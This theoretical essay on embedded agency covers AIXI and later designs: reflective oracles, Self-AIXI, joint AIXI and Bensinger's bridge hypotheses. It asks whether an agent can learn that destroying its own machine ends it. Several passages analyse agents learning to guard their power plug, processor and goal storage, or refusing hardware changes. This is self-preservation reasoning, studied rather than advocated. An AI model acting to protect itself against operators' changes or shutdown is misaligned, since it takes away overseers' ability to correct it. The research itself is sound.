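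He imagined an agent that runs some approximation of AIXI on a computer in an indestructible box. One wire brings its percepts in, and another carries its actions out. The universe follows simple laws that the agent can discover. Two programs predict its percepts perfectly by simulating the whole universe, including the agent's computer, and reading the percepts from the input wire. Model 1 sets the output wire to whatever action the agent chooses. In Model 2, the simulated computer sets the output wire, regardless of the agent's choice.

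The two models agree about everything that actually happens, because the simulated computer works out the same actions as the real one. But Model 1 needs extra code to specify which voltages to set and when. Christiano estimated the length of this code at 10,000 bits and thought even that was optimistic. The Solomonoff prior therefore gives Model 2 about 2^10,000 times as much weight.

Model 2 contains nearly everything the robot was supposed to learn from the wrecks. In it, one of the machines on the factory floor computes the robot's choices, and the press would stop it from doing so. Yet the model gives the robot no reason to avoid the press, because its predictions don't depend on what the agent chooses. If the simulated robot stays at its bench and earns 6, Model 2 predicts 6 whether the agent considers staying or stepping under the press.

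This would do no harm by itself. When a program predicts the same reward for every action, the agent's choice depends on the other programs, and if Model 1 came next, the agent would behave normally. Christiano worried about the programs in between. His Model 3 ignores the agent's actions unless the agent outputs one particular string of 19 bits, and then it predicts a large reward. If that rule takes 100 bits, Model 3 is still 9,900 bits shorter than Model 1. The agent tries the string, gets no reward, and moves on to a program with a different string, and there are far more such strings than it could ever try.

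Christiano called the example intentionally silly and didn't expect this exact behaviour. His point was that some arbitrary set of programs would govern what the agent did.

A reader objected in the comments on *AIXI and Existential Despair* that for every program that rewards a string, there is another of about the same length that punishes it, so the two should cancel. Christiano had conceded in the post that this was possible but found it "outlandishly unlikely". For Model 1 to determine what the agent does, these programs would have to cancel so closely that the remainder is smaller than Model 1's own share, which is about one part in 2^9,900 of Model 3's. The two kinds of program are also unequal because rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no program can punish an agent that is already getting 0.

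Wyeth raised a different objection. AIXI's programs receive its actions as input, so they never have to explain them. If the arm always follows the recorded commands, then "my command moves the arm" is a short and perfect explanation. Whether it is shorter than a physical one depends on what the agent already knows. Christiano assumed an agent that has the laws and starting conditions of the entire universe, from which it can derive the behaviour of its own computer without further information. A real robot has only a rough model of its room, so a physical explanation would also need a description of its processor and everything stored there, which could easily take more than 10,000 bits.

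Wyeth thought the argument applied better to agents whose actions can be corrupted, or to versions of AIXI that predict actions and percepts as a single sequence, like the variant he studied with Hutter. Wyeth and Hutter note that a program in that variant gains weight if it assigns high probability to the agent's past actions, so a good model of the processor has an advantage it doesn't have in ordinary AIXI.

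Christiano saw a way an approximate agent might avoid this problem. The agent can't fully simulate its own computer, so it can check Model 2's predictions for only a few of the bits on the output wire, but it can check Model 1's for nearly all of them. If it treats each unchecked bit as a coin toss, each one halves Model 2's weight, and 10,000 of them cancel Model 2's lead. Christiano didn't think anyone should rely on this, because a sensible reasoner would give some fixed probability to Model 2 getting every bit right, and that probability would not shrink with each unchecked bit.

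The agent might also be able to watch its own hardware. Once it can see an event inside the computer that causes the voltage on the wire, Model 1 must use physics to predict that event, as Model 2 does. Model 1 then gains almost nothing from setting the wire by hand. So if Christiano is right, the mirrors and data links that matheist wanted to give the agents could do harm, because the better they revealed how the agent's computer worked, the more likely the agent would be to believe that its choices made no difference.

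### What the robot would protect

In *Can AIXI be trained to do anything a human can?* (2014), Stuart Armstrong accepted that an agent like AIXI can't identify the computer running its code with "me". But he thought it could learn to defend itself when it can translate harm to itself into harm elsewhere. He had argued earlier that, with practice, AIXI would probably protect its power source.

A power cut shows how such a translation could work. A robot that has been without power for an hour finds at its next percept that the clock has jumped and a batch of parts has spoiled. To the robot, the world has skipped an hour, and it has lost reward as a result. If this has happened several times after someone pulled a certain plug, the robot will guard the plug, even though it does not know that it stopped thinking while the power was off.

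The same test can be applied to other kinds of damage:

| Damage | What the agent can observe when it happens on a small scale | Does it learn to be careful? |
|---|---|---|
| A broken camera or arm | Blank pictures, or commands that do nothing | Yes, if its reward falls |
| A faulty wire from the processor to the arm | An arm that disobeys the recorded command | Yes, if its reward falls |
| A power cut | A world that skips ahead | Yes, if the skip costs reward |
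| A cut cable between linked machines | Blank pictures from the other side | Yes, but it mistakes the other side for dead |
| A slower or damaged processor | Poor choices that look like its own | Not reliably |

A designer could try to protect the processor directly. The commenter christopherj suggested multiplying the agent's utility, the quantity it tries to maximise, by zero if a certain computer stops working or certain bits change without passing a safety check. The agent would then behave as if it were terrified of death without understanding it. Quill_McGee replied that such an agent probably wouldn't drop an anvil on its head, but it wouldn't improve itself either. The designer would also have to specify in advance which computer and bits to protect, so the agent would not have worked out for itself that they mattered.

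The press is comparatively easy for the robot to learn to avoid, because it crushes the camera, the arms and the processor together. A robot that has lost reward through a broken arm has a reason to stay away from the press, unless its prior favours a program that treats total destruction as an exception. A machine that removed only the processor would be much more dangerous. The robot could watch it disable ten other robots, correctly predict that each would stand idle afterwards, and still expect to go on choosing well after losing its own processor.

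## Agents whose hypotheses include machines like themselves

A robot may know everything about processors and still expect to go on choosing well without its own, because it has never connected the idle machines it has watched with the way it makes choices itself. Bensinger traced part of this problem to a formal limit of AIXI, none of whose hypotheses describes a machine that runs AIXI. He concluded that neither of two identical AIXIs could learn anything about its own computations directly from the other's.

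Researchers have since designed several agents that try to overcome this limit. Such a design might give the robot an accurate model of its twin, but the robot could predict its twin perfectly and still plan as though nothing could interfere with its own decisions.

### Why AIXI is missing from its own class

AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its class. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that it is not even limit computable, so no program that keeps revising its guess about AIXI's next action is guaranteed to eventually settle on the right answer.

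AIXItl is computable, but it has a similar problem because it runs too long to be one of its own hypotheses. It considers only programs of at most l bits that need at most t steps of computation for each time step. Running them all takes roughly t × 2^l steps. If l is 1,000 and t is a trillion, AIXItl needs about 10^313 steps per time step, while each program it considers may take at most 10^12. Raising the limits doesn't help, because AIXItl always needs about 2^l times as long as it allows its hypotheses. Critics also describe it as longer than l bits, which would exclude it as well.

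Bensinger asked why AIXItl would consider itself similar to the agents in its class when it can only form hypotheses about much smaller ones. It could, however, consider a badly damaged version of itself. A version limited to programs of 20 bits and 1,000 steps would need only about a billion steps, well within the trillion-step limit. AIXItl can therefore model damage more easily than an upgrade, which would produce a machine even further beyond its limits.

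### Knowing about something larger than oneself

In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia objects that a small program can contain general facts about larger ones. A brain can think about a galaxy without being as complex as one, and mathematicians often reason about uncomputable agents. Bensinger replies, as he did about physicalists, that such a program would still have to outweigh its simpler rivals.

Benja Fallenstein (2015), in *self modeling and motivated value selection*, gave an example of such a general fact, based on an idea of Bill Hibbard's. Suppose an agent's average score rises significantly every time it upgrades the computer it runs on. A model far too small to simulate the real world, including the agent, could still learn this pattern and predict a higher score after the next upgrade. By the same reasoning, it could predict a lower score after damage.

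The pattern helps a small model because the model can't compute exactly what each action will achieve. It helps AIXI's programs less, because they can often predict the reward from the recorded actions without modeling the processor that chose them.

One of the AIXI researchers who commented anonymously on Bensinger's posts thought that no agent, human or artificial, could completely understand its own workings. People can learn how their observations and rewards depend on what they have seen and done, and the researcher thought AIXI learns the same thing.

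That answer works well for wrecked machines. A person can know that crushing a brain stops it from working without having a complete theory of the brain, and a wrecked AIXI is a much simpler object than a working one. If the ten machines on the factory floor run AIXI, the robot can't model them exactly while they work, but it can predict very reliably that they will do nothing after the press has crushed them.

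The limit is more serious for machines that still work. The theorem that bounds AIXI's prediction errors requires the true environment to be in AIXI's hypothesis class. If another machine on the floor runs AIXI, no program in that class describes the factory exactly, so the theorem does not apply. Game theorists call the condition that fails here a "grain of truth", meaning that each player's beliefs give nonzero probability to what the others actually do.

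### Reflective oracles

Giving the hypotheses more computing power through a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program will ever finish, still does not let them include the predictor that uses them. With the oracle, they can compute the forecasts of the ordinary Solomonoff predictor. But no program with the same oracle can compute the forecasts of the best predictor for this larger class of hypotheses. According to *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026), the same limit applies to any oracle whose answers involve no chance.

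*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates the difficulty with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. If the first is certain to choose heads, the second can predict this and choose tails, but then the first can predict that and switch to tails too. The players can't settle this by running each other's programs, because neither would ever finish.

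Their solution is an oracle that answers questions about machines that can themselves consult the oracle. A program queries whether a given machine outputs 1 with probability greater than some number p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

An example of why randomness helps is a machine that queries the oracle about whether it is more than 50% likely to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

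| How often the oracle answers yes | How often the machine outputs 1 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Never | No |
| 70% of the time | 30% of the time | No |
| 50% of the time | 50% of the time | Either |
| 30% of the time | 70% of the time | Yes |
| Never | Always | Yes |

Only the middle row is consistent, so the oracle has to toss a fair coin. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle can answer all such questions consistently. In Matching Pennies, the oracle's random answers lead each player to choose heads half the time. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. A reflective oracle can answer questions about machines that use that same oracle, which *Embedded Agency* contrasts with an infinite hierarchy of ever stronger oracles.

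Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute then let AIXI's hypotheses consult a reflective oracle. Wyeth and Hutter explain that the resulting agent, reflective AIXI, is no harder to compute than the environments in its class, so one of its hypotheses can contain another agent just like it. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, which means a program could approximate reflective AIXI with guesses that improve the longer it runs. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses such oracles to solve the grain-of-truth problem for a large class of games.

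Reflective AIXI could model a working twin exactly, including what the twin would choose at the edge of the press. But it plans as if it will itself make the best available choice at every later step. Wyeth and Hutter call it an excellent approach to embeddedness, but note that it has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

Agents that use reflective oracles also can't represent death as a missing percept. In the class that Kusum describes, the oracle assigns to percepts any probability that a program leaves unassigned by outputting nothing. Suppose a program outputs a lit lamp with probability 30%, a dark lamp with probability 50%, and nothing with probability 20%. The oracle's answers then imply a probability between 30% and 50% for the lit lamp, and the dark lamp gets the remainder. If the program is certain to output nothing, the lit lamp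 can get any probability from 0 to 1.

A robot with this class of hypotheses would have to represent its end as an endless black screen with no reward. That representation has the same value as silence, but it may take more code. A program that searched the wreckage for a working memory and found none would now predict whatever percepts the oracle filled in, rather than fall silent.

Unlike AIXI, the original agents of Fallenstein and colleagues have hypotheses that simulate a world and return a description of what happened, and they value that description instead of a stream of rewards. This could help the robot, because such a program can contain the agent's own machine as an ordinary object. It could simulate the robot stepping under the press and making no choices for the rest of the day, and the robot could rank that outcome below a day's work at its bench.

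However, the robot would not have worked out for itself which machine it was. To compare its options, the agent considers what would happen if its decision-making component output each action. The paper assumes the agent already has a model of these outcomes, so someone must have told it where in the world its decisions take effect.

### Uncertainty about one's own policy

Self-AIXI, an agent from 2023, has hypotheses about both its environment and its own policy. It plans only its next action and predicts its later actions from its past behaviour.

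Self-AIXI could be more careful with its processor than AIXI. When the engineer offered AIXI a small bonus to accept a slower processor, it expected a total of 7 but earned about 4, less than the 6 it would have earned by refusing. A Self-AIXI that has often worked with slow processors has a record of the poor choices it made with them. If it expects to choose as poorly again, it predicts a total of about 4 and refuses the offer.

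The robot has no such record for the loss of its whole processor, so it would have to learn from other machines. Self-AIXI can't do this, because, as Wyeth and Hutter point out, it treats agent and environment as independent. Its starting weight for any pair of hypotheses, an environment ν and a policy π, is the weight of one multiplied by the weight of the other. After any history, the weight of the pair is proportional to

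$$\bigl[w_\nu\times\nu(\text{percepts}\,\|\,\text{actions})\bigr]\times\bigl[w_\pi\times\pi(\text{actions}\,\|\,\text{percepts})\bigr]$$

The first bracket measures how well ν predicted what the robot saw, given what it did. The second measures how well π predicted what the robot did, given what it saw. Two policies can fit all the robot's past actions equally well even if the robot would go idle without its processor under one and keep choosing well under the other. Watching ten other robots go idle changes the weights in the first bracket but leaves the odds between these two policies at their prior value.

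Wyeth and Hutter add that Self-AIXI requires a set of policies that includes an optimal one, and that reflective oracles make such a set easy to find. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* constructs a self-predicting agent whose beliefs about its own policy are consistent. This consistency doesn't remove the difficulty with the wrecks, because that difficulty comes from multiplying the two sets of weights.

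### Predicting actions and percepts together

Joint AIXI, the variant of AIXI that Wyeth and Hutter studied, drops the assumption of independence and uses one Solomonoff prior for actions and percepts together. A single program can then describe how machines of a certain make select their actions, and apply that description to both the robots on camera and the robot itself.

Seeing idle robots now gives the robot evidence about its own policy. It rules out programs in which every machine keeps choosing well without a processor. A program can still predict this for the robot alone, but only by treating it as an exception. The probability of that exception depends on how many bits it takes to specify, as it did for Stop and Continue.

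But joint AIXI doesn't plan with this belief. Its formula still assumes the best action at every future step, so it would expect a total of 7 from the slower processor even if it were sure it would choose badly. It also updates on the actions it considers while planning. A program that predicts random choices between two actions assigns a probability of 1 in 1,024 to ten correct choices in a row, so when the robot imagines making those choices, it treats them as evidence that its processor is fine.

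Joint AIXI can also fail to learn a world that copies its actions. In Wyeth and Hutter's version, the agent chooses 0 or 1, observes nothing, and receives a reward equal to its choice. Ordinary AIXI learns the copying rule quickly. If the rule takes 10 bits to describe, AIXI's total prediction error is at most about 7, whatever actions it takes.

Joint AIXI can fail when an adversary picks its actions. The proof adapts a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about sequences in which every second bit repeats the one before. As Kusum explains, the adversary uses the predictor's forecasts to choose the other bits. It can choose them so that the predictor keeps giving the repeated bit a probability well below 1, however often the rule has held.

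Solomonoff normalisation fixes this, as it does in any deterministic environment, so the unnormalised version must have been leaving probability unassigned rather than giving much of it to the wrong reward. If unassigned probability means a chance of death, this joint AIXI keeps expecting to die, step after step, in a world that contains only a copying rule. Ordinary AIXI has the opposite fault, since it grows more confident of surviving the next step even when the danger is real.

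A real joint AIXI would choose its own actions, rather than having an adversary choose them. In the copying environment, its best choice would be 1 every time. If it settled on that, its history would be an endless string of 1s, which any Solomonoff predictor can learn. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI's own actions would lead it to behave well in reasonable environments. They also leave open whether the normalised version can learn environments that involve chance, though they think it unlikely.

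Kusum has since answered the corresponding question for predictors with a reflective oracle. They learn the copying rule no matter who chooses the other bits, and they also learn rules that involve chance. The proof constructs a rival that follows the rule wherever it applies and otherwise repeats the predictor's own forecasts. With a reflective oracle, this rival belongs to the predictor's class, so the predictor can do only a limited amount worse than the rival. No ordinary program can compute the ordinary predictor's forecasts, so a rival built from them may fall outside that predictor's class. The proof therefore doesn't apply to the ordinary predictor, and whether it learns rules that involve chance remains an open question.

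The rule that crushed machines stop moving is a partial rule of this kind, because it predicts nothing about the rest of the factory. Kusum's predictor could learn it even if the other machines behaved in ways no program could predict. The guarantee still allows mistakes, and the robot's prediction about itself and the press could be one of them. If the length of the rule's description plus a fixed constant is 100 bits, the expected number of predictions that are off by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500.

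### Learning from similar agents

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines joint prediction with reflective oracles. The agent's hypotheses are whole "universes" that generate its actions as well as its percepts. They include every computable universe, as well as universes containing other agents of the same kind. Several such agents can therefore predict one another consistently, even though each is predicting the others' predictions.

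The paper gives two reasons why agents might be similar. They may have a common origin, like AIs built from one model or animals that share genes, or they may have arrived separately at the same way of doing a task. Machines of the same make on a factory floor are similar for the first reason, and perhaps for both. The paper also has a theorem that the Solomonoff prior favours such similarity, but it guarantees only that an agent's policy and its environment carry some information about each other, possibly very little.

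The paper's main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one agent. With invented payoffs, each copy gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In classical game theory, each copy should defect, because defecting gives it a higher payoff whatever the other does. An embedded agent that is certain its copy will choose as it does compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. It treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's, whereas the robot needs to reason from what happened to the copy to what would happen to itself.

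The robot's choice depends largely on how it turns its predictions into actions. The paper allows either full planning or distillation, Self-AIXI's method of relying on a prediction of its own later behaviour. If the robot plans by taking the best action at every future step, it would make joint AIXI's mistake about the slower processor. With distillation, it could turn the offer down after only watching other machines struggle with slow processors. It would expect a total of 4 from accepting if it is like them and 7 if it isn't, so it should refuse if it thinks the chance that it is like them is above one third.

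The same reasoning applies to a machine that removes only the processor. Suppose the reward is then 1 a step for a robot that keeps choosing well and nothing for an idle one. In one universe, every robot without a processor goes idle, and this robot would repeat an empty command forever. In another, this robot alone would carry on choosing. If the first universe has a probability above 40%, the robot stays at its bench because it expects its own policy to stop. The preference for similar agents favours the first universe, but the second also contains similar agents and differs only by making an exception for this robot when it loses its processor. Both universes predict the same ten idle machines, so watching more of them would not change the odds.

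## Bridge hypotheses and how they would carry the inference

The hardest premise for the robot to learn by watching is that its own perceiving and thinking depend wholly on its machine. AIXI can't fully represent this premise, because AIXI's choices come from outside every program in its hypothesis class. Bensinger proposed agents that could hold the premise as an ordinary belief, with a probability that evidence can raise or lower. He called such beliefs bridge hypotheses in *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013), where he wrote up ideas that Yudkowsky first explained on Facebook.

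A physical hypothesis describes what the world contains and how it changes, for example that a robot's memory chip holds a high voltage whenever light reaches a sensor. A bridge hypothesis connects something in that description with the agent's experience, for example that the robot sees a lit lamp whenever the chip's voltage is high. The robot needs this connection to check a theory about voltages against its data, because the theory predicts only voltages and the data consist of images and rewards. Bensinger uses "experience" to mean any data the agent uses to update its beliefs, and does not assume that the agent is conscious.

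Bridges can cover more than the senses. One might link an agent's sense of how much memory it is using to particular chips, or link a decision to the movement that follows. Bridges also differ in strength: in a weak bridge, an experience and a physical state only occur together, while in a strong one, the experience is that state. The robot needs a strong bridge, since an experience that only accompanies a circuit might continue without it.

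AIXI also has a rule connecting its hypotheses with its data, but it cannot doubt or revise the rule. The rule is that its next percept is whatever the program prints next. Bensinger calls a fixed rule of this kind a bridge axiom. He objects to building one into an AI because the designers are not certain how its perceptions arise from its hardware, and preventing the AI from doubting the rule would not make the rule correct.

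One reader replied that AIXI would form a bridge anyway, in the procedure that a simulation of the factory uses to turn the robot's memory into percepts. That seems right for percepts, but the procedure cannot link AIXI's choices to a processor. The reader also warned that if the procedure has no defined result once the machine is gone, AIXI has to use other models of its percepts. An AIXI whose rewards had been unusually low might expect higher rewards from those models, and so might prefer the crash.

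### Cai's grid of tiles

Bensinger's main example is an imaginary agent called Cai, which sees four patches of colour at a time and tries to predict the next four. Cai believes that it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid, that every tile is white, grey or black, and that fixed laws determine how the tiles change. It can sense only the four tiles that share an edge with it. So far it has seen four sets of colours:

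| Step | Below | Left | Above | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cyan | yellow | yellow | magenta |
| 2 | cyan | yellow | yellow | yellow |
| 3 | cyan | yellow | cyan | magenta |
| 4 | cyan | yellow | yellow | yellow |
| 5, if Hypothesis A is true | cyan | yellow | cyan | magenta |
| 5, if Hypothesis B is true | cyan | magenta | cyan | magenta |

Cai never sees the shades themselves, so it has to work out both the laws of the grid and how shades correspond to colours. Bensinger describes two hypotheses that fit all four steps.

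Hypothesis A has a simple bridge. Black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta, whichever way Cai looks. But the laws in Hypothesis A are complicated. Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, except that a white tile with white on one side and grey on the opposite side turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it also touches a third white tile.

Hypothesis B's only law is that neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades. But its bridge is more complicated, because a grey tile directly above Cai looks cyan, as if it were black.

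At step 4, both hypotheses place a grey tile in the upper right corner, and B places another in the upper left. Under A, the tile to Cai's right then turns grey and the one above Cai turns black. Under B, the tiles to the left, above and to the right all turn grey. Both therefore predict cyan above Cai, for different reasons, but only B predicts magenta on the left, so Cai can rule one of them out at the next step.

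Cai can't be a single black tile, since its reasoning is too complex. Either its computations take place outside the grid, or the grid is more complex than Cai believes. Bensinger later drew a larger version, in which Cai's body is a block of nine tiles and finer patterns carry out its reasoning. This Cai can form bridges to its own hardware as well as to its surroundings. It can consider a hypothesis in which an anvil lands on its sensors and its sequence of colours stops.

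### The cost of a bridge

If bridge hypotheses weren't penalized for complexity, Cai could defend any theory of the world by changing the bridge. Bensinger imagines a universe consisting of a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of its atoms to some complex experience. Requiring bridges to be extremely simple is the opposite mistake, because Cai would then conclude that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its own mental states, so that an object exists whenever Cai experiences it.

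A simple way to avoid both mistakes is to charge for physics and bridge together, extending the Solomonoff prior to pairs of hypotheses:

$$P(\text{physics},\text{bridge})\;\propto\;2^{-\left(\ell(\text{physics})+\ell(\text{bridge})\right)}$$

Here ℓ is the length in bits. Suppose ordinary physics takes 200 bits and a bridge to the robot's circuits takes 40, for a total of 240. The apricot's physics might take only 50. But if the robot has had a thousand percepts and the bridge to the apricot must list each one at 10 bits, the total is 10,050, and the odds against the apricot are 2^9,810 to 1. If the prior counted only the physics, it would favor the apricot by 150 bits.

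The formula is based on the assumption that a bit of bridge should carry the same penalty as a bit of physics. In an invented example, Hypothesis A might have 30 bits of physics and 6 of bridge, and Hypothesis B 20 and 14. The totals are 36 and 34, so B is four times as probable as A. If bridge bits counted double, the totals would be 42 and 48, and A would be 64 times as probable as B. In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014), Bensinger acknowledged that designers might penalise complexity in bridges too heavily or too lightly compared with complexity in physics.

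This combined prior resembles AIXI's. AIXI gives a program that simulates the same physics and reads out percepts by the same rule about the same weight as this prior gives the matching pair of physical and bridge hypotheses. But AIXI also considers programs that simulate no physical world, such as one that only extends the pattern of past camera images. The combined prior excludes those programs, and its bridges can link both the agent's percepts and its decisions to its hardware.

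### From the wrecks to the robot's own experience

With a bridge, the inference from the ten wrecks would have four steps:

1. By watching the press and the other machines, the robot learns physics that applies to every machine of its make.
2. By comparing its own data with what it can observe of its hardware, it learns which physical states match its experiences.
3. The physics predicts that a crushed machine has none of those states.
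4. The robot concludes that if the press crushed its machine, nothing would correspond to any further experience of its own.

AIXI can learn the physics without a bridge hypothesis, but the robot needs one to get from the state of a machine to a conclusion about itself.

People took a long time to find their own bridge hypothesis. Aristotle thought the brain was an organ for cooling the blood. As Bensinger tells it, researchers opened the heads of people who looked like them, saw a fine mesh of connected cells under the microscope, and concluded that the same organ in their own heads did their thinking. They never examined their own brains, so they relied on physical resemblance to apply the discovery to themselves.

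A robot might find a bridge hypothesis more easily. Bensinger imagines an AI that can decode what it sees into binary data and look at its own transistors through a microscope. It finds that each transistor has a positive or negative voltage. It then only has to determine whether positive means 1 or 0, so its bridge hypothesis needs just one bit of information.

The robot would first have to find the right transistor. Say it can read one bit of its own memory from the inside and see 1,024 memory cells under the microscope. With two possible codings for each cell, it has 2,048 candidate bridge hypotheses. If the cells vary independently, each reading rules out about half of the wrong ones, and after twenty readings the chance that any wrong one is left is about 1 in 500.

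Changing a cell provides better evidence than watching it. One reader suggested that AIXI could find a strange laptop, notice that it sees blue whenever it flips a certain bit in the laptop, and conclude that the laptop is itself. Alternatively, its designers could tell it, since children also have to be taught that they think with their brains. Bensinger answered that AIXI cannot represent "this laptop is me", and that an agent that could should treat the designers' statement as a revisable hypothesis.

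Now suppose that the robot has settled on its physics and is comparing four bridges. The lengths are again invented:

| Bridge | Bits | Share at first | Share after two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place: my experiences are the voltages at this spot in the factory | 30 | 78.0% | 0% |
| Atoms: they are the voltages in these particular atoms | 32 | 19.5% | 0% |
| Circuit: they are the states of the working circuit that controls this robot | 35 | 2.4% | 99.2% |
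| Survivor: the same as Circuit, but they continue in another form once the circuit is beyond repair | 42 | 0.02% | 0.8% |

First, engineers wheel the robot to another part of the factory. Its experiences go with it, which refutes Place. Then they replace its chips with new ones holding the same data, and its experiences continue as before, which refutes Atoms. Circuit is seven bits shorter than Survivor, so it is 128 times as probable.

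Neither test required a machine to break. The wrecks provide physical evidence that the press leaves no working circuit. If they make the robot 99% sure of that, its probability that the press would end its experiences is 0.99 × 0.992, or about 98%.

Circuit matches experiences to a working circuit, and a crushed machine doesn't have one, so the hypothesis needs no separate instruction to stop. Bensinger told the commenter HoverHell that an accurate and complete bridge for an agent that can die should include the conditions under which a physical state corresponds to no experience at all. Circuit meets this requirement without any extra bits.

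In his dialogue with Xia, Bensinger applies the same method to a hallucinogen he has never tried. He can learn what it does to other brains, use the bridge hypotheses he accepts in his own case to infer what those people experience, and then infer what he would experience himself. He admits that his bridge hypotheses are too poor to predict this in detail. Inferring other people's experiences also adds little unless they report them, because if the drug would put his brain into the same state as theirs, he can apply his bridge hypotheses to that state directly.

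### Whether the bridge repeats the dispute over length

HoverHell wondered whether covering the destruction of part of the agent would make the bridge more complex in a way the agent could never verify. The programs Stop and Continue had the same problem, since they agreed about every wreck and differed only on the robot's own future percepts. Circuit and Survivor likewise agree about everything the robot has experienced. The odds between them depend on seven bits that the example assumed, and a different reference machine could reverse those odds too.

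The robot has no data from any time when its power was off, as Circuit predicts. A bridge on which experiences continue whenever the circuit is off does not predict these gaps, unless it also explains why the robot has no record of those experiences. Survivor therefore has to treat a circuit that nobody will ever restart differently from one that is only switched off. Other machines could report similar gaps after being restarted, which would support Circuit against bridges on which the power makes no difference, but no crushed machine can report whether Survivor is true.

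Bensinger hoped that designers could build an agent robust enough to correct a mistaken bridge hypothesis quickly when its predictions failed. But he told HoverHell that an agent can't update after dying, so it has to form any correct belief about its own death in advance.

He wrote in 2014 that bridge hypotheses needed "a sensible prior", and that even formalising how they should work in principle was an open problem. Nobody has proved that a combined prior over physics and bridges would predict death better than the Solomonoff prior does. The combined prior rules out some programs that have no physical world and could otherwise outweigh a realistic one, but it still leaves a choice like the one between Circuit and Survivor.

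### What a bridge changes in behaviour

The commenter laofmoonster thought that bridges only pushed the problem back a step, and wondered what in a bridge hypothesis makes one end a "self" and leads the agent to behave differently. AIXI could hold a magnifying glass in front of its camera and learn how the glass affects the picture. In laofmoonster's view, this would be almost a bridge, but AIXI would remain as Cartesian as before.

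A reader of the earlier post gave an example of a new bridge hypothesis changing behaviour. The reader would agree to have a cancerous leg cut off to save their life. But if scientists showed that the leg was the seat of intelligence and consciousness, and that the brain only did things like regulating the heartbeat, the reader would want to keep the leg no matter what. The reader took this to show that an agent could learn to protect the right hardware without a concept of self. The example also answers part of laofmoonster's question, since someone can change their mind about surgery after learning which organ does their thinking.

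Without such a link, an agent might even have a reason to remove its processor. Another reader compared AIXI's view of the inside of its own computer to a circuit diagram in which an unnecessary, noisy component shares a power supply with important ones. In AIXI's models, the wires that carry its actions matter, but the circuits that compute those actions appear to do nothing useful, and they use power, produce heat and could short-circuit. The reader thought AIXI would treat these circuits as a kind of brain parasite and carefully cut them out.

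An agent with a bridge hypothesis linking its decisions to those circuits would know what the circuits are for, but its planning method must also use that information. Joint AIXI could learn that it would choose badly with a slow processor, yet it still planned as if it would choose well. Laofmoonster is right on this point, because an agent's belief about itself doesn't change its plans if its planning method ignores that belief.

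Bensinger's improved Cai uses a bridge hypothesis. Suppose Cai's goal is to turn as many tiles grey as possible, and it has learned that its left side senses and its right side moves. It predicts that if its sensor broke, its actions would fit the world less well and fewer tiles would turn grey, so it protects the sensor. It protects the part that stores its goals for the same reason. Cai doesn't need to fear death to do this, but it has to predict its future actions from the state of its hardware instead of assuming that they will be the best available.

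*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a game in which an agent's thinking can have physical consequences that the agent needs to foresee. The agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one, for a reward of 1, or crack the box and take all ten, for a reward of 10. Cracking the box requires an extremely long computation, and the box destroys the prizes if a thermometer detects that the agent's hardware is too hot.

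AIXI's framework can't describe this game because an environment receives only the agent's actions, not the heat from computing them. AIXI therefore could not represent how a long calculation would affect the thermometer. An agent with a bridge hypothesis linking its computations to its chips could predict that the calculation would heat them, and could take the single prize instead. Whether a clever agent could crack the box and stay cool would depend on its hardware.

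### Soares's three open questions

Soares also tried to state the general problem of naturalized induction as precisely as Solomonoff had stated his own. Solomonoff's version scores a predictor A as follows:

$$SI(A)=\sum_{M}2^{-\langle M\rangle}\,S_M(A)$$

M is a program that could be the environment, and ⟨M⟩ is its length in bits. S_M(A) measures how much probability A gave to each bit M produced. To score an agent that is part of its environment, a theorist would have to replace the set of environments, the measure of success and the weights.

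The set should contain only environments that include the agent and compute it, since almost no program does. But Soares found it hard to say what it means for an environment to "embed" an algorithm, the relation a bridge hypothesis is supposed to describe. The set must also contain the real world, whatever that turns out to be. Physicists once thought the world was Newtonian, so a designer who allowed only today's physics might exclude the real one.

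Measuring success raises other difficulties. It is unclear whether an agent should score higher for building new sensors, or for changing its surroundings so that they become easier to predict. Solomonoff's score also adds up only the steps at which the environment produces a bit, and A predicts only the probability that the next bit will be a 1. Failing to predict that the bits will end therefore doesn't affect a predictor's score. A score for agents that can die would need to reward that prediction.

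The weights should favour simple worlds, but Soares noted that it may be hard even to define simplicity for a set of "possible realities". The combined prior over physics and bridges might solve this part of the problem, but it doesn't determine which environments belong in the set or how to score a correct prediction of one's own death.

### Which machines count as the agent

*Naturalized induction*, a 2017 post on the Alignment Forum, asks how an agent should find itself in a model of the world. In its example, five possible worlds start out equally probable. Two contain no agents, and a third contains no agent that has seen what this agent has just seen. The agent can rule out those three and give each of the other two a probability of one half. This reasoning assumes that the agent can recognise which physical things in a world are seeing what it sees.

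In an example called One Button Per World, whether you should press a button depends on which agents count as you. There are two possible worlds, each with a similar agent in a room with a button. Pressing the button is worth 1 in the first world and −50 in the second. You know that the agent in the first world is you. If the agent in the second world would also count as you, you can't rule that world out. With equal probabilities, pressing is then worth (1 − 50)/2, or −24.5, so you shouldn't press. If the other agent would not count as you, you can infer from your own existence that you are in the first world, so you should press.

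The agent in the second world might be the robot with a different processor. If the robot's bridge hypothesis identified it only with its present processor, the robot would dismiss a world in which engineers had already replaced that processor, and would ignore that world's dangers.

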